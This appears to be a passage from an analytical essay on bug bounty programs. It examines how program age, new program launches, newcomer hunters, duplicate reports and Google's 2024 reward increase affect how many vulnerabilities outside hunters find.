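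A loss of 0.067 reports per new program could add up when many programs open in a month. HackerOne's platform started in December 2013, according to Maillart and colleagues, and HackerOne counted over 1,400 customers by August 2019, an average of just over 20 new ones a month. If 20 programs opened in a month, the central estimate implies that each existing program would receive 1.3 fewer reports than if none had opened. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 4.5 reports to a gain of nearly two. The median program received only four valid reports a month, so the study can't rule out either a serious loss or a modest benefit.

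The large number of observations doesn't help much here, because every program faces the same number of launches in a given month and the study covers only 66 months. Maillart and colleagues' regression has the same weakness and covers a shorter period.

Both studies could also be right about their own samples. Maillart and colleagues studied only public programs, and Sridhar and Ng suggest that private ones may lose less to new programs because they have a more stable group of hunters. HackerOne was also recruiting throughout the period, so new hunters may have joined as new programs opened. Sridhar and Ng warn that the effect of new programs could become much more noticeable if the platform runs out of new hunters.

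### The effect of age

Sridhar and Ng found a clearer effect of age. A program at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th percentile, with other factors held equal. They estimate that a program receives 0.128 fewer reports a month for each extra month of age, so the two ages must be about 20 months apart.

The loss is 64% of the median program's four reports a month, but only about a fifth of the average, which a few busy programs pull up to about 13. Maillart and colleagues' curve implies a 44% fall between, for example, months 6 and 26, so the two studies broadly agree.

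The effect appeared only when Sridhar and Ng gave each program its own baseline, which compares each program with itself at different ages. Without the baselines, the estimated decline was just 0.021 reports a month and not statistically significant. This may be because the organisations that joined HackerOne early were different from later ones. If early customers had larger or more interesting systems, their programs could still get many reports after years of decline, and a comparison between programs would hide the effect of age.

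The true effect of age on an unchanged program could be larger still. Sridhar and Ng had no reliable measure of scope, and organisations may add systems to their programs over time. HackerOne also invites more hunters to a private program when reports fall below its target, which would partly offset a decline.

Ng worked in HackerOne's data science department, and the company had an interest in the results. It could use them to reassure existing customers that new programs do them no clear harm. The age result was less welcome because, according to the paper, HackerOne's success depends on convincing customers that programs remain valuable as they age. That result is therefore harder to dismiss as a product of the company's interests.

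Neither result is very robust, however. An earlier version of the project, Sridhar (2019), in *Hacking for Good*, found instead that new programs reduced reports to existing ones, and it did not confirm that reports fall with age. Maillart and colleagues and the 2015 trend tests independently support the decline with age, but published studies still disagree about whether hunters leave for new programs.

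### Hunters' own reasons

Hunters' accounts suggest that many prefer new programs, but age is rarely their main concern. Akgul and colleagues interviewed 24 hunters, of whom 12 preferred newer programs and six preferred older ones. Eleven treated age as a sign of saturation, meaning how much attention a program has already received for its scope, and generally expected younger programs to have more bugs left. Those who liked older programs mentioned the programs' experience in handling reports and the greater public information about them. Three hunters pointed out that older programs also release new code.

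In a separate survey of 159 hunters, age ranked only 13th of 15 factors in choosing a program. The researchers' estimated weights for each factor imply that a hunter would consider scope more important than age about 87% of the time. The number of reports or hunters a program already had mattered more than its age but much less than scope and pay. Hunters may therefore move to a new program for its wide scope or good rewards rather than because it is new.

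Hunters also leave for reasons that have little to do with the remaining bugs or rival programs. When Akgul and colleagues asked another 56 hunters why they stopped working on programs and what difficulties they faced, 30 mentioned slow or missing responses and 26 mentioned disappointing decisions, such as a lower reward than expected. Only eight mentioned boredom or the launch of a more interesting program.

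These answers come from people who were still active enough for the researchers to reach, and people don't always know why they lost interest. But the answers show that a study of launches alone will miss much of how hunters shift their attention.

### Have the bugs run out, or have the hunters left?

A program's monthly finds depend on how much people search and how quickly they find bugs when they do:

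finds = hours of searching × finds per hour

Suppose that valid reports fall from 20 a month to eight. Hunters may be searching less, or bugs may have become harder to find, and the records of valid reports would look the same either way. If hunters have cut their searching from 1,000 hours a month to 400, they still find a bug every 50 hours, and the software is about as easy to break into as it was at launch. The organisation should then try to win back their attention. If they still search for 1,000 hours, each bug now takes them 125 hours, and an attacker with similar skills would probably need longer too. More hours from the same kind of hunter would then bring little.

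Rule changes can also reduce the number of finds. *the world of bug bounty june 3th* (bugbountyworld, 2026) reports that one private program has stopped paying for low-severity bugs. If hunters stopped reporting these bugs, the program would record fewer finds even with the same software and crowd.

The most direct way to separate the two explanations would be to measure how much time hunters spend searching. Some programs already require hunters to use test accounts or connect through a private network. Akgul and colleagues found that some hunters dislike this because it lets the organisation monitor their traffic. An organisation that logs this activity could count active hunters and estimate their hours, including those of people who found nothing. If hours fell while finds per hour stayed level, declining attention would explain the drop in finds.

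Platforms could test whether new programs draw hunters away from old ones by measuring how much each hunter searched an old program before and after joining a new one, then comparing the change with that of similar hunters who did not join. If those who joined cut back sharply while the others carried on, the new program probably drew them away. An equal drop in both groups would mean that they had probably lost interest in the old program anyway.

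A sudden change in attention can also reveal whether bugs remain. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* examines Google's reward increase of July 2024, after which reports of high-value bugs rose significantly. Higher rewards don't add bugs to software, so unless hunters had been holding bugs back, there were still bugs that people could have found by searching harder. The result can't show how many bugs were left, or whether a smaller company's program would respond the same way.

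A randomised experiment would better show why finds fall. Maillart and colleagues recommend that organisations publicise major software updates to create a second launch surge, and that platforms point newly enrolled hunters towards older programs. A platform could test the second idea on a random half of its older programs. If finds in that half rose with the extra hours, the decline would have been largely due to hunters spending less time on those programs. If the extra hours produced almost nothing, the remaining bugs would be hard to find, at least for those hunters.

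Organisations could also find out when each bug entered the code. Suppose hunters find 92 bugs in a program's second year. If 80 of them were already there at launch, the first year's crowd missed them, and more may remain. If 80 came from code written after launch, hunters may have found most of what they could in the original software, and finds continue because developers keep adding bugs.

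## Do newcomers and specialists find different bugs?

An organisation whose finds are falling may recruit new hunters, hoping they will notice what the existing ones have missed. The case for doing so can rest on any of three claims:

- Newcomers find bugs.
- Newcomers find different kinds of bugs from veterans.
- Newcomers find bugs that veterans would have missed.

The records clearly support only the first. Newcomers can also find different kinds of bugs without finding any that others would miss. Suppose a program's veterans would eventually find 60 memory errors and 40 permission errors. A newcomer who reports ten of those 40 permission errors has a very different mix from theirs, but she has only sped up the discoveries. Another newcomer reports six memory errors and four permission errors, the same mix as the veterans', but none of the ten is among their 100, so the organisation would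 not have learned of them without her.

### New reporters in open-source projects

*Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* (Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues, 2021) has the most detailed count of newcomers. It covers the Linux kernel, PHP, the Apache web server and Mozilla's software, mainly the Firefox browser and the Thunderbird email program. The researchers used security advisories, bug trackers and other public sources to identify 2,193 people and organisations who had reported 4,756 vulnerabilities by January 2021, about 84% of those on public record for the four projects. Many of these reporters were not bounty hunters. At least 27% of Mozilla's vulnerabilities earned a bounty, but almost none of Linux's did.

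The researchers measured concentration by finding the point where the percentage of top reporters and the percentage of reports they submitted add up to 100%. At Mozilla, the top 22% of reporters submitted 78% of the reports, a ratio of 78/22. If everyone had submitted the same number, the ratio would be 50/50.

| Project | Vulnerabilities with a known reporter | Individual reporters | Concentration |
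|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 2,085 | 917 | 78/22 |
| Linux | 1,955 | 790 | 72/28 |
| PHP | 520 | 277 | 70/30 |
| Apache | 196 | 160 | 59/41 |

Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that a figure like 90/10 would mean the wider community hardly takes part, while 50/50 would mean a project lacks dedicated searchers. The figure also depends on the number of reports per person. Apache had only slightly more vulnerabilities than reporters, so most people probably reported just one. Its figure would have stayed near 60/40 even if a single person had made all the reports beyond one each.

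Roughly half of the people who reported a vulnerability to Mozilla or Linux in any given year were first-time reporters, and each project gained between 40 and 90 of them a year. This is strong evidence that newcomers find bugs. New hunters also contributed to the rise in valuable reports after Google increased its rewards.

Newcomers may make up half of the reporters but supply much less than half of the reports. If 50 newcomers report one flaw each and 50 returning reporters average four, the newcomers supply 20% of the total. Some first-time reporters may also be specialists with experience in other software.

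Projects need some newcomers just to replace the people who leave. The median time between first and latest report was more than eight years for Mozilla's ten most prolific reporters, but only three for Linux's. Mozilla's top ten typically had their best year about three years after their first report. The researchers suggest this could reflect a learning curve, but it isn't much evidence of one, because a reporter whose output varied at random over eight years would have her best year after about four years on average.

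### Specialists among the most prolific reporters

Only 83 of the 2,193 reporters had found vulnerabilities in more than one of the four projects, and 14 in three or more. Only iDefense appeared in all four, and its bounty program probably passed on the work of many people. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that reporters specialise in one project. But part of the pattern arises because most people reported little, and someone with a single report can't appear in two projects. A fairer test would include only people with at least two reports.

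There is better evidence that people specialise in certain kinds of flaw. The researchers sorted the vulnerabilities into six categories, such as memory errors and poor input checking. For each person with at least 20 reports in a project, they tested whether that person's mix of categories differed from the project's overall mix.

| Project | Prolific reporters | Mix differs from the project's | Mix differs, and over half of reports are in one category |
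|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 49 | 33 | 21 |
| Linux | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| PHP | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Apache | 0 | – | – |

The test should flag about 5% of people by chance, or two or three of Mozilla's 49, so 33 is far too many to be luck. However, some of the 33 may differ from the overall mix because of when they were active. If memory errors were rarer in a project's early years, someone who reported bugs only then would differ even if she was typical of her time. Comparing each person with others active in the same years would correct for this.

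Half of the prolific reporters had found flaws in at least four of the six categories, but many also shared a speciality. Of the 21 focused reporters at Mozilla, 13 concentrated on memory errors, while ten of the 13 at Linux concentrated on security measures such as permissions and encryption. The researchers suspect that the memory specialists run fuzzers, which are tools that feed software unusual input until it crashes, and that the others look for flaws that don't cause crashes.

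In the detection model, ten hunters who specialise in the same kind of hard bug find fewer bugs than ten with different specialities. So another memory specialist might add less to Mozilla than someone with a rarer skill. For example, none of the focused reporters at Linux concentrated on race conditions, which are bugs that depend on the order in which simultaneous operations finish.

These results don't cover newcomers, because the test requires at least 20 reports from each person. One report isn't enough to show a person's speciality, but researchers could pool the reports of all first-time reporters in a given year and compare them with those of that year's returning reporters.

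The closest existing comparison is from Wooyun, where occasional hunters found more of the rarer kinds of flaw than prolific hunters did. Peters quotes Zhao as saying that a preliminary analysis of HackerOne showed very similar patterns. Peters presents the Wooyun result as a reason to attract new hunters, but occasional hunters aren't necessarily new. Someone who sends one report a year for three years is an experienced hunter in the occasional group, and the prolific group's totals include reports its members made when they were new.

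### Hunters who stay and hunters who roam

Bounty hunters seem to move between targets more than the reporters in the open-source study. In the 82 programs Hata and colleagues examined, 826 of the 2,504 hunters, or about a third, had earned bounties from more than one program. The hunters had far more programs to choose from, and most covered websites or mobile apps, where a hunter can often reuse a technique.

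Hata and colleagues looked for patterns among these 826 hunters, using the 14 most popular programs. Their method, archetypal analysis, finds a few extreme profiles and describes each person as a blend of them. It produced three:

- Less active hunters had a few bounties, often from Yahoo, AT&T, PayPal, Slack or Facebook.
- "Project-specific" hunters worked on Chromium and Mozilla, and sometimes GitHub.
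- "Non-specific" hunters worked on many programs, but not Chromium or Mozilla.

Most people were close to the less active profile. Among active hunters, those who roamed outnumbered those who stayed with particular projects.

"Project-specific" is a slightly odd name, because the analysis left out the 1,678 hunters who had worked on only one program. Hunters who work on both Chromium and Firefox, which are rival browsers, may be specialising in a kind of software rather than being loyal to one organisation. Huang and colleagues found that even HackerOne hunters with several programs tend to concentrate on a few.

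Hata and colleagues also asked the seven hunters in their survey about their motives. All three project-specific hunters wanted to make the products secure and to help users and developers, as well as to earn money and a reputation. Three of the four roaming hunters mentioned bounties, but only one mentioned making products secure. All three project-specific hunters, but none of the roaming hunters, said they contributed partly because they liked the organisation. One project-specific hunter wanted vendors to share information and stories instead of just paying for reports. Hata and colleagues therefore advise managers to show appreciation to project-specific hunters and keep in touch with them, and to attract roaming hunters with reasonable bounties. Seven people are too few to show how common these motives are.

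Hata and colleagues didn't compare the bugs the two groups found. The groups may well find different ones, since the project-specific hunters spent much longer on each bug. But they may have needed the extra time only because browser bugs take longer to find than website bugs, whoever is looking.

### Staff and outside hunters

Comparing people who search the same software avoids this problem. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compared reports from staff and outside hunters for Chromium and Firefox. Staff count as the veterans here because they know the code and work on it continuously.

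In Chromium, the most common flaw in internal reports was reading or writing outside a block of memory, which made up 32.5% of them. Outsiders most often reported the use of memory after the program had released it. In Firefox, both groups most often reported memory-bounds errors. Staff reported more flaws in the JavaScript compiler than in any other part of Firefox, while outsiders reported the most in the code that handles the structure of web pages. The groups also differed significantly in the severity of the flaws they reported and the programming languages involved.

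Chromium had more than 12,000 reports each from staff and outside hunters, so even a difference of two percentage points in how often the two groups reported one kind of flaw would be statistically significant. The difference in the most common Chromium flaw is more informative than significance alone, and Atefi and colleagues reasonably conclude that outside hunters complement the staff's expertise.

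Outsiders and staff may find different bugs partly because they search at different times. About 79% of outsiders' Chromium reports concerned stable releases, the versions that ordinary people use, compared with 50% of internal reports. If a flaw was already present during development, staff had a chance to catch it before release and didn't, but they might have found it a month later if the outsider hadn't reported it first. Most flaws in both browsers had only one recorded finder, but that doesn't show that others would have missed them, because nobody can rediscover a flaw once developers have fixed it.

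### New people or new code?

Newcomers may also keep finding bugs because developers keep adding them. According to Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* (2026), half of the 125,183 kernel bugs Qu analyzed were found within 0.7 years of entering the code, and 86.5% within five years. Most were probably not security flaws, which may last longer because they needn't disrupt ordinary use. The figures also leave out bugs nobody has found yet. Still, if a newcomer reports a flaw in code that is six months old, veterans have had only six months to find it.

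New code could explain why so many reporters are new each year, even if newcomers are no different from veterans. Suppose developers add 100 flaws a year, 100 equally skilled people find one each, and newcomers replace half of those people every year. Half of the reporters will then be new each year, and they will find half of the flaws. Without the newcomers, the remaining 50 people might have found many of the same flaws.

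New code doesn't necessarily favour newcomers either. Shi, Zou and colleagues found in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* that both projects became less vulnerable over the years, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code and that developers tend to make similar security mistakes. A veteran who knows those mistakes can look for them in each new release.

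The age of the flaws could help distinguish the two explanations. Linux developers often label a fix with the change that introduced the bug, so researchers could compare the ages of the flaws that newcomers and veterans report in the same year. If the flaws newcomers reported had typically been in the code for six years, and those veterans reported for one, newcomers would be finding bugs that veterans had overlooked. If both groups mostly reported recent flaws, new code would be the more likely explanation.

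### Had missed or would have missed?

Earlier searchers who missed an old flaw might still have found it eventually. In 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found 271 unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, some of them up to 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*. The oldest flaws were not in new code, so earlier searchers had missed them. But SecurityWeek quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that an elite human researcher could have found every bug Mozilla had seen. More hours from the people already searching might therefore have uncovered some of the same flaws.

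To find out what veterans would have missed, researchers need to know how much veterans' and newcomers' finds overlap. Lists of credited reporters usually omit anyone who found a flaw second, but a program's duplicate reports include some of those people. A program could compare how often veterans duplicate one another's finds with how often they duplicate newcomers' finds, counting only flaws that stayed open for similar lengths of time. If veterans duplicated 10% of other veterans' finds but only 2% of newcomers', the newcomers would probably be finding bugs that veterans tend to miss. If both figures were 10%, a newcomer's finds would overlap with the veterans' work about as much as another veteran's would.

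## How often do two hunters find the same bug?

When two hunters report the same flaw, the organisation could have done without one of them, at least for that bug. Such duplicates are therefore the most direct evidence of how much hunters differ. Many duplicates suggest that hunters' searches are correlated, while few suggest that hunters look in different places or have so far covered only a small part of the software.

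Published lists of fixed bugs hide most duplicates. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, point out that OpenSSL's list credits only Neel Mehta with Heartbleed, although Codenomicon found it within days of him. Once a fix is out, nobody has much reason to report the flaw again, so later finds leave no record. Finds by staff can also go unrecorded. Someone reported a Chromium flaw on March 21, 2012, and someone else did a week later. In April, a member of Chrome's security team commented that Google had found it too. Without the second report, the flaw would have counted as a single find.

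### Duplicates in Chromium and Firefox

Bug trackers, the databases in which developers handle incoming reports, keep duplicates. Atefi and colleagues used data from the Chromium and Firefox trackers up to September 2022. Developers link each duplicate to an earlier report, which may itself be a duplicate, so the researchers followed the links back to the original. They excluded repeat reports by the same person and cases in which Mozilla had replaced an incomplete report with a fuller one.

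Duplicates made up 3,905 of Chromium's 25,358 valid reports (15%) and 1,262 of Firefox's 6,066 (21%). The share of flaws rediscovered is lower, because several duplicates can concern the same flaw. If a program has ten flaws and one of them attracts ten duplicates, half of its 20 reports are duplicates, but hunters have rediscovered only 10% of its flaws. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Chromium alone, found that about 10% of 17,826 flaws had a duplicate, and those flaws averaged nearly two duplicates each.

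Atefi and colleagues also separated stable releases from development releases, which mostly testers and hunters use:

| Release | Flaws rediscovered | Outside hunters with a report | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 8.6% | 1,297 | 81 |
| Chromium, development | 4.3% | 198 | 12 |
| Firefox, stable | 9.3% | 413 | 74 |
| Firefox, development | 12.4% | 285 | 103 |

They conclude that flaws are harder to find in stable releases than in development releases. Chromium's stable releases had more than six times as many hunters as its development releases, and those hunters had more than six times as long to repeat a find, but the rediscovery rate was only twice as high. The Firefox evidence is weaker because flaws in its development releases stayed open longer than those in its stable releases. The hunter counts also leave out staff and automated tools, which report many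 of the development flaws.

### Why repeats come early

Extra time adds less than one might expect, because most duplicates arrive soon after the first report. Atefi and colleagues estimated the chance that someone rediscovers a flaw on day *t*, provided that developers have not yet fixed it. For Chromium, the fitted curve is:

chance of rediscovery on day *t* ≈ 0.01 × *t*<sup>−0.70</sup>

This gives about 1% on the first day, 0.2% on the tenth and 0.04% on the hundredth. The daily chances add up to roughly 10% over the first 100 days and, if the curve continued, another 3% over the next 100. Sivagnanam and colleagues found a steeper decline, with an exponent of −1.06, when they followed each flaw until its fix reached users.

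Atefi and colleagues infer that people find a limited pool of flaws quickly, while others may stay hidden for a long time. But differences in difficulty alone would not produce this curve. If half of all flaws had a 1% chance of rediscovery every day and the other half had none, the average would stay at 0.5% a day as long as developers fixed both kinds equally fast. The average falls only if developers fix the easy flaws sooner or something leads several people to the same flaw at about the same time.

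Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, suggests why hunters might find the same bugs. They use similar tools, and when a new class of flaw becomes known, many of them look for it in the same popular products. They also turn to new kinds of target at the same time. For example, people published 22 flaws in the graphics libraries of various operating systems between August and October 2004. New code could have a similar effect by giving hunters the same new place to look.

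Atefi and colleagues considered another explanation, that hunters who find flaws in development releases wait to report them until a stable release, when the reward would be higher. They found no evidence in either browser's reward rules that rewards are higher for stable releases.

### Outside hunters, staff and attackers

Hunters rediscover some kinds of flaw more often than others, but the kinds also differ in how long they stay open. In both browsers, hunters rediscovered low-severity flaws more often than moderate ones, and Atefi and colleagues suggest that low-severity flaws may be easier to find. But Chromium's developers took 114 days on average to fix a low-severity flaw and only 47 to fix a moderate one, so hunters had more than twice as long to find it again. Critical flaws had the highest rediscovery rate of all, even though Chromium's developers fixed them in 28 days on average.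 High rewards may lead many hunters to search for the same serious flaws.

In the earlier Chromium study, about two-thirds of Google's internal reports came from automated tools, mainly a fuzzer called ClusterFuzz. Sivagnanam and colleagues separated these from reports by Google's staff. In stable releases, memory-bounds errors made up 43% of the staff's reports, 30% of the tools' and 22% of the outside hunters'. Outside hunters reported relatively more flaws in the user interface. So staff and outside hunters reported different mixes of bugs even when the tools' reports were excluded and only stable releases were compared.

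The overlap between hunters and attackers matters most for security, because a bounty prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw before it was fixed. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. All the exploited Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 79% of outside hunters' reports, and 71% were high severity, compared with 45% of those reports. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited the XPConnect component, which hunters seldom reported on.

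They recommend steering hunters towards the flaws that attackers use, but the evidence that hunters' finds differ from those flaws is weak. Sivagnanam and colleagues counted 170 exploited Chromium flaws by searching the tracker for phrases such as "exploited in the wild". These flaws differed from hunters' finds in type but not significantly in severity, whereas severity did differ in the later study. The result seems to depend on how researchers identify exploited flaws. Attackers also have good reason to ignore minor flaws and unreleased versions, so their choices don't show which flaws they can find.

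### Why other estimates differ

Published rediscovery rates range from under 1% to 40%, largely because the studies measure different things over different periods. Ozment made one of the first counts, in response to Eric Rescorla's argument that rediscovery is so rare that hunting for flaws does little good. He used Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, and checked with the finders or their published accounts that they had worked independently. He considers his count too low, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone and a second finder counted only if they found the flaw before it was patched. Half of the rediscovered flaws had gone unpatched for more than four months, although most patches seemed to take less than three.

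Herr and colleagues used mainly high-severity and critical flaws from four projects. Their first version, in July 2017, relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chromium's tracker, but many of these marked repeat reports from ClusterFuzz or from the same person. In October they published a revision that counted only reports from different parties, which lowered the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each. They still counted a flaw as rediscovered if both ClusterFuzz and an outsider had found it. The revision also dropped their estimate that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government might explain up to a third of the zero-days detected each year. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows of it.

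In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined how many zero-days in a private stockpile other people had since found. According to CyberScoop, the share was 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years.

| Study | Flaws | Second find | Share rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | Microsoft credits another independent finder | 7.7% |
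| Herr and colleagues | 1,798 in Chrome | another party reports it before the fix | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | 472 in Firefox | another party reports it before the fix | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | 352 in Android | another party reports it before the fix | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | 57 in OpenSSL | the project credits two separate finders | 3.5% |
| Ablon and Bogart | a private stockpile | the flaw becomes public within a year | 5.7% |

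The RAND rates are low partly because another group's discovery counted only if it became public. A second spy agency could have found the same flaw and kept quiet. In a bug tracker, duplicate reports count whether or not anyone publishes them. People who stockpile flaws may also prefer obscure ones that will last. RAND's figures are therefore a better guide to how long a secret flaw stays secret than to how often bounty hunters find the same bug.

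The measured rate also depends on how projects record who found a bug. The OpenSSL figure rests on two flaws. Herr and colleagues treated finders whose names the project joined with "and" as collaborators, and those joined with "&" as independent. If the records had included Heartbleed's second finder, the count would have been three. Estimates differ even for Chrome, for which they cite an earlier figure of 4.6%, less than half their own.

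### Are 30–40% of bounty reports duplicates?

Cuevas and colleagues say that duplicates make up 30–40% of submissions, well above the browser figures, but they didn't measure this themselves. Their study consisted of focus groups with the top five teams in a hacking competition. They give the figure in their review of earlier work, without describing the programs or reports it covers. The nearest citation is to a 2016 workshop paper by Zhao, Laszka, Maillart and Grossklags. If the figure comes from that paper, it covers the platforms' first few years.

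A duplicate rate of 35% would mean much more overlap than in Chromium. If hunters rediscovered only 10% of flaws, those flaws would have to average more than five duplicates each to produce that rate, compared with nearly two in Chromium. But platform figures may include duplicates of reports that were wrong or out of scope, which the browser studies exclude. All of these figures also predate the surge in AI-assisted reports.

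### Estimating how many bugs remain

Duplicates can help estimate how many bugs nobody has found, through a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose that one hunter finds 40 bugs and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The second hunter has found 12 of the first hunter's 40 bugs, or 30%. If she has also found 30% of all the bugs, there must be 100, because 30 is 30% of 100. In symbols, if the hunters find *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> bugs and have *m* in common, the estimated total is:

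*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> / *m* = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together they have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different bugs, so about 42 of the estimated 100 should remain. With so few bugs in common, chance can change the estimate a lot. An overlap of nine would have given an estimate of 133, and an overlap of 15 would have given 80.

A more serious problem is that some bugs are easier to find than others, as in the detection model. The first hunter's 40 bugs are not a fair sample, because they include more than their share of easy ones, which the second hunter is also likely to find. The following software has 200 bugs, but the two hunters would still expect to find 40 and 30, with 12 in common:

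| | Bugs | First hunter finds | Second hunter finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 16 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Hard | 180 | 24 | 18 | 2.4 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The formula would give the right answer for each row separately: 16 × 12 / 9.6 = 20 easy bugs and 24 × 18 / 2.4 = 180 hard ones. Applied to the totals, it gives 100, half the true number, because the second hunter found 30% of the first hunter's bugs but only 15% of all the bugs. It therefore implies that 42 bugs are left to find, when there are really 142.

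More generally, let *p* and *q* be the two hunters' average chances of finding a bug, and let *c* be the covariance between their chances, which is positive if the bugs that are easier for one tend to be easier for the other. The overlap is then about *N*(*pq* + *c*) bugs instead of *Npq*, and the formula gives:

estimate ≈ *N* × *pq* / (*pq* + *c*)

In the example, *p* is 0.2, *q* is 0.15 and *c* is 0.03, so the estimate is half of *N*. Any positive *c* makes the estimate too low.

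Duplicates cluster on certain bugs. In Herr and colleagues' data, about 20% of the rediscovered Chrome flaws had more than one duplicate. If all the flaws had been equally easy to find and open for equally long, we would expect only about 6%. For Android, the figure was about 30%, compared with an expected 12% or so. One flaw in their data had 11 duplicates. Some flaws stayed open longer than others, which explains part of the clustering, but some were probably also much easier to find.

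In a live bounty program, other errors push the estimate up. If developers fix six of the 12 shared bugs before the second hunter reaches them, she will find 24 bugs, six of them shared, and the estimate will rise from 100 to 160. Hunters with different specialities also find fewer of the same bugs than chance would predict, which makes *c* negative. An organisation could avoid the first problem by having both hunters search the same unchanged version and report everything they find. If they have similar skills, the result is best treated as a minimum.

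## Is it better to open a program to everyone or to pay a few experts?

An organisation that wants more good reports can let in more hunters or pay more to attract better ones. The best evidence on higher pay comes from Google, which raised its top rewards by about 200% in July 2024. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, by six Google researchers, analyses 957 bugs that 487 hunters found in the company's main program in 2023 and 2024. Monthly finds rose by about 37% after the increase, and the most valuable finds rose far more. The number of new hunters did not rise, but a few newcomers were very productive.

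### Google's reward increase

Google had barely changed the program's rewards since 2013. In July 2024 it raised the highest reward, for a flaw that lets an attacker run code on its servers, from $31,337 to $101,010. It hardly changed the rewards for flaws in its least important products.

The researchers compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. Google received about 13 more bugs a month after the increase (95% interval: 4 to 22). But monthly counts might have been rising anyway, so the researchers also fitted one line to the counts before July and another to those after it, and measured the gap between the lines in July. The gap was again about 13 bugs, but its interval was wider, from −2.5 to 28.6. This second method measures an immediate jump, so it could miss the effect of hunters who started searching harder in July but found nothing until the autumn.

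Two other Google programs, which cover abuse of its services and its open-source software, kept the same posted rewards and served as a comparison. Their finds rose by 11%, from 14.9 to 16.5 a month, which could easily be chance. If the main program would also have grown by 11% without the increase, higher rewards account for about 26 of the 37 percentage points of its growth. This estimate is rough because the two comparison programs are small and cover different software.

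The overall rise also depends on Google's cloud products, which had supplied about 40% of the bugs. Google gave them a separate program in October 2024, and the publicity may have attracted hunters. When the researchers left out all cloud bugs, the total no longer rose. They could not tell whether the publicity had caused the earlier rise or a large grant in December had drawn some top hunters away from their usual work.

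The rise in valuable bugs is more convincing because it remains when the cloud bugs are excluded. Google received about six bugs in its top tier, which covers its most sensitive systems, in the 18 months before the reward increase and about 20 in the six months after. Reports that its reviewers marked as exceptional rose from about 27 to 34 over the same periods, although the second was a third as long. Google also redefined its tiers in July 2024, so some of the top-tier rise could come from the new definitions, but that would not explain the rise in exceptional reports.

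### How much do hunters respond to pay?

Pay elasticity is the percentage change in bugs reported divided by the percentage change in reward. If rewards double and finds rise by 20%, the elasticity is 0.2. The Google researchers calculated it from the average amount the company actually paid for each bug. The groups in this table overlap:

| Bugs | Extra bugs a month | Pay elasticity | 95% interval |
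|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| Exceptional reports | 4 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| High or critical severity | 6 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| All | 13 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |

The top-tier interval is very wide because Google received only six top-tier bugs before the increase. The elasticity would have been about 4.6 if it had received nine, and about 15 if it had received three. The response was probably large, but nobody should expect another doubling of rewards to bring seven times as many of these bugs. Top-tier and exceptional finds tapered off later in 2025, perhaps because hunters had already found the easier ones.

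Severe bugs had a much lower elasticity. Google received about six more of them a month, but it had already been receiving roughly ten, so the percentage increase was smaller. Severity describes what an attack can do and tier describes which system it affects, so a severe flaw in a minor product can still be in a low tier.

Sridhar and Ng had earlier estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for the median HackerOne program. In their main regression, paying 1% more was associated with about 0.008 more valid reports a month. That is a 0.2% increase, or an elasticity of 0.2, for a program that receives four reports a month, and an elasticity of 0.06 for one that receives 13.

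Their estimate covers reports of every kind, so it should be compared with Google's 0.21 for all bugs. The two estimates are close, and the large gap appears only when Google's most valuable bugs are counted separately. Sridhar and Ng thought their figure was probably too low because they had no data on severity. Even if two programs offer the same rewards, one that receives a single critical bug in a month has a high average bounty and few reports, while one that receives ten trivial bugs has a low average bounty and more reports. This makes high pay look less effective than it is.

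Google's overall figure has a similar weakness. Suppose a program receives ten bugs a month at $1,000 each, and higher top rewards lead hunters to send nine of these and one worth $20,000. The average payment rises to $2,900 but the number of bugs stays at ten, so the elasticity is zero even though the hunters responded exactly as the organisation hoped. In Google's two comparison programs, the average payment rose by 76% even though the posted rewards had not changed.

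Elasticity also determines what each extra bug costs. With an elasticity of 0.2, an organisation that doubles its rewards from $1,000 to $2,000 gets 12 bugs instead of ten and pays $24,000 instead of $10,000. Each of the two extra bugs costs $7,000, because the organisation also pays more for the ten it would have received anyway. Google would have received very few top-tier bugs without its increase, so it paid little extra for those. Based on the study's averages, each additional top-tier bug cost about $17,600, only slightly more than the average top-tier reward of $16,600 after the increase. Raising rewards only for rare, valuable bugs is therefore much cheaper than raising all rewards.

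### Who found the extra bugs?

The higher rewards seem to have changed who searched and what they searched for, without making the crowd much larger. Hunters who had reported to Google before accounted for much of the rise in high-value bugs. Their total finds fell, but no more than usual, since some hunters always stop taking part. Newcomers found a larger share of all bugs than in the previous six months or the same months of 2023.

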